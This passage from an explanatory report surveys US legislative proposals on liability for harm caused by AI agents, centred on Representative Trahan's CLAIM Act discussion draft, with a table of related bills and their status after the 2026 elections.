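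Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, according to her announcement in Targeted News Service. The bill would clarify when developers are liable for harm by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties, such as the hospital, have no contract with the developer and never agreed to take the risk. Trahan had also cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, which relies on outside verifiers, so she apparently regards lawsuits as a supplement to audits.

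| Proposal | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, S. 2081 (June 2025) | Protects developers when professionals use their products | Introduced |
| AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 (September 2025) | Applies product liability to AI systems | Introduced; referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| Trump America AI Act (March 2026) | Creates a duty of care for developers and deployers | Discussion draft |
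| AI Agent Accountability Act (fall 2026) | Makes developers and operators liable for hacking by agents | Introduced |
| CLAIM Act (October 2026) | Makes it easier for third parties to sue over harm by agents | Discussion draft |

The three introduced bills face the same January 2027 deadline as the FRONTIER Act. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 elections and are preparing new bills on company liability, independent testing and consumer protection, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Those bills would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, and his administration has so far preferred to rely on existing liability laws.
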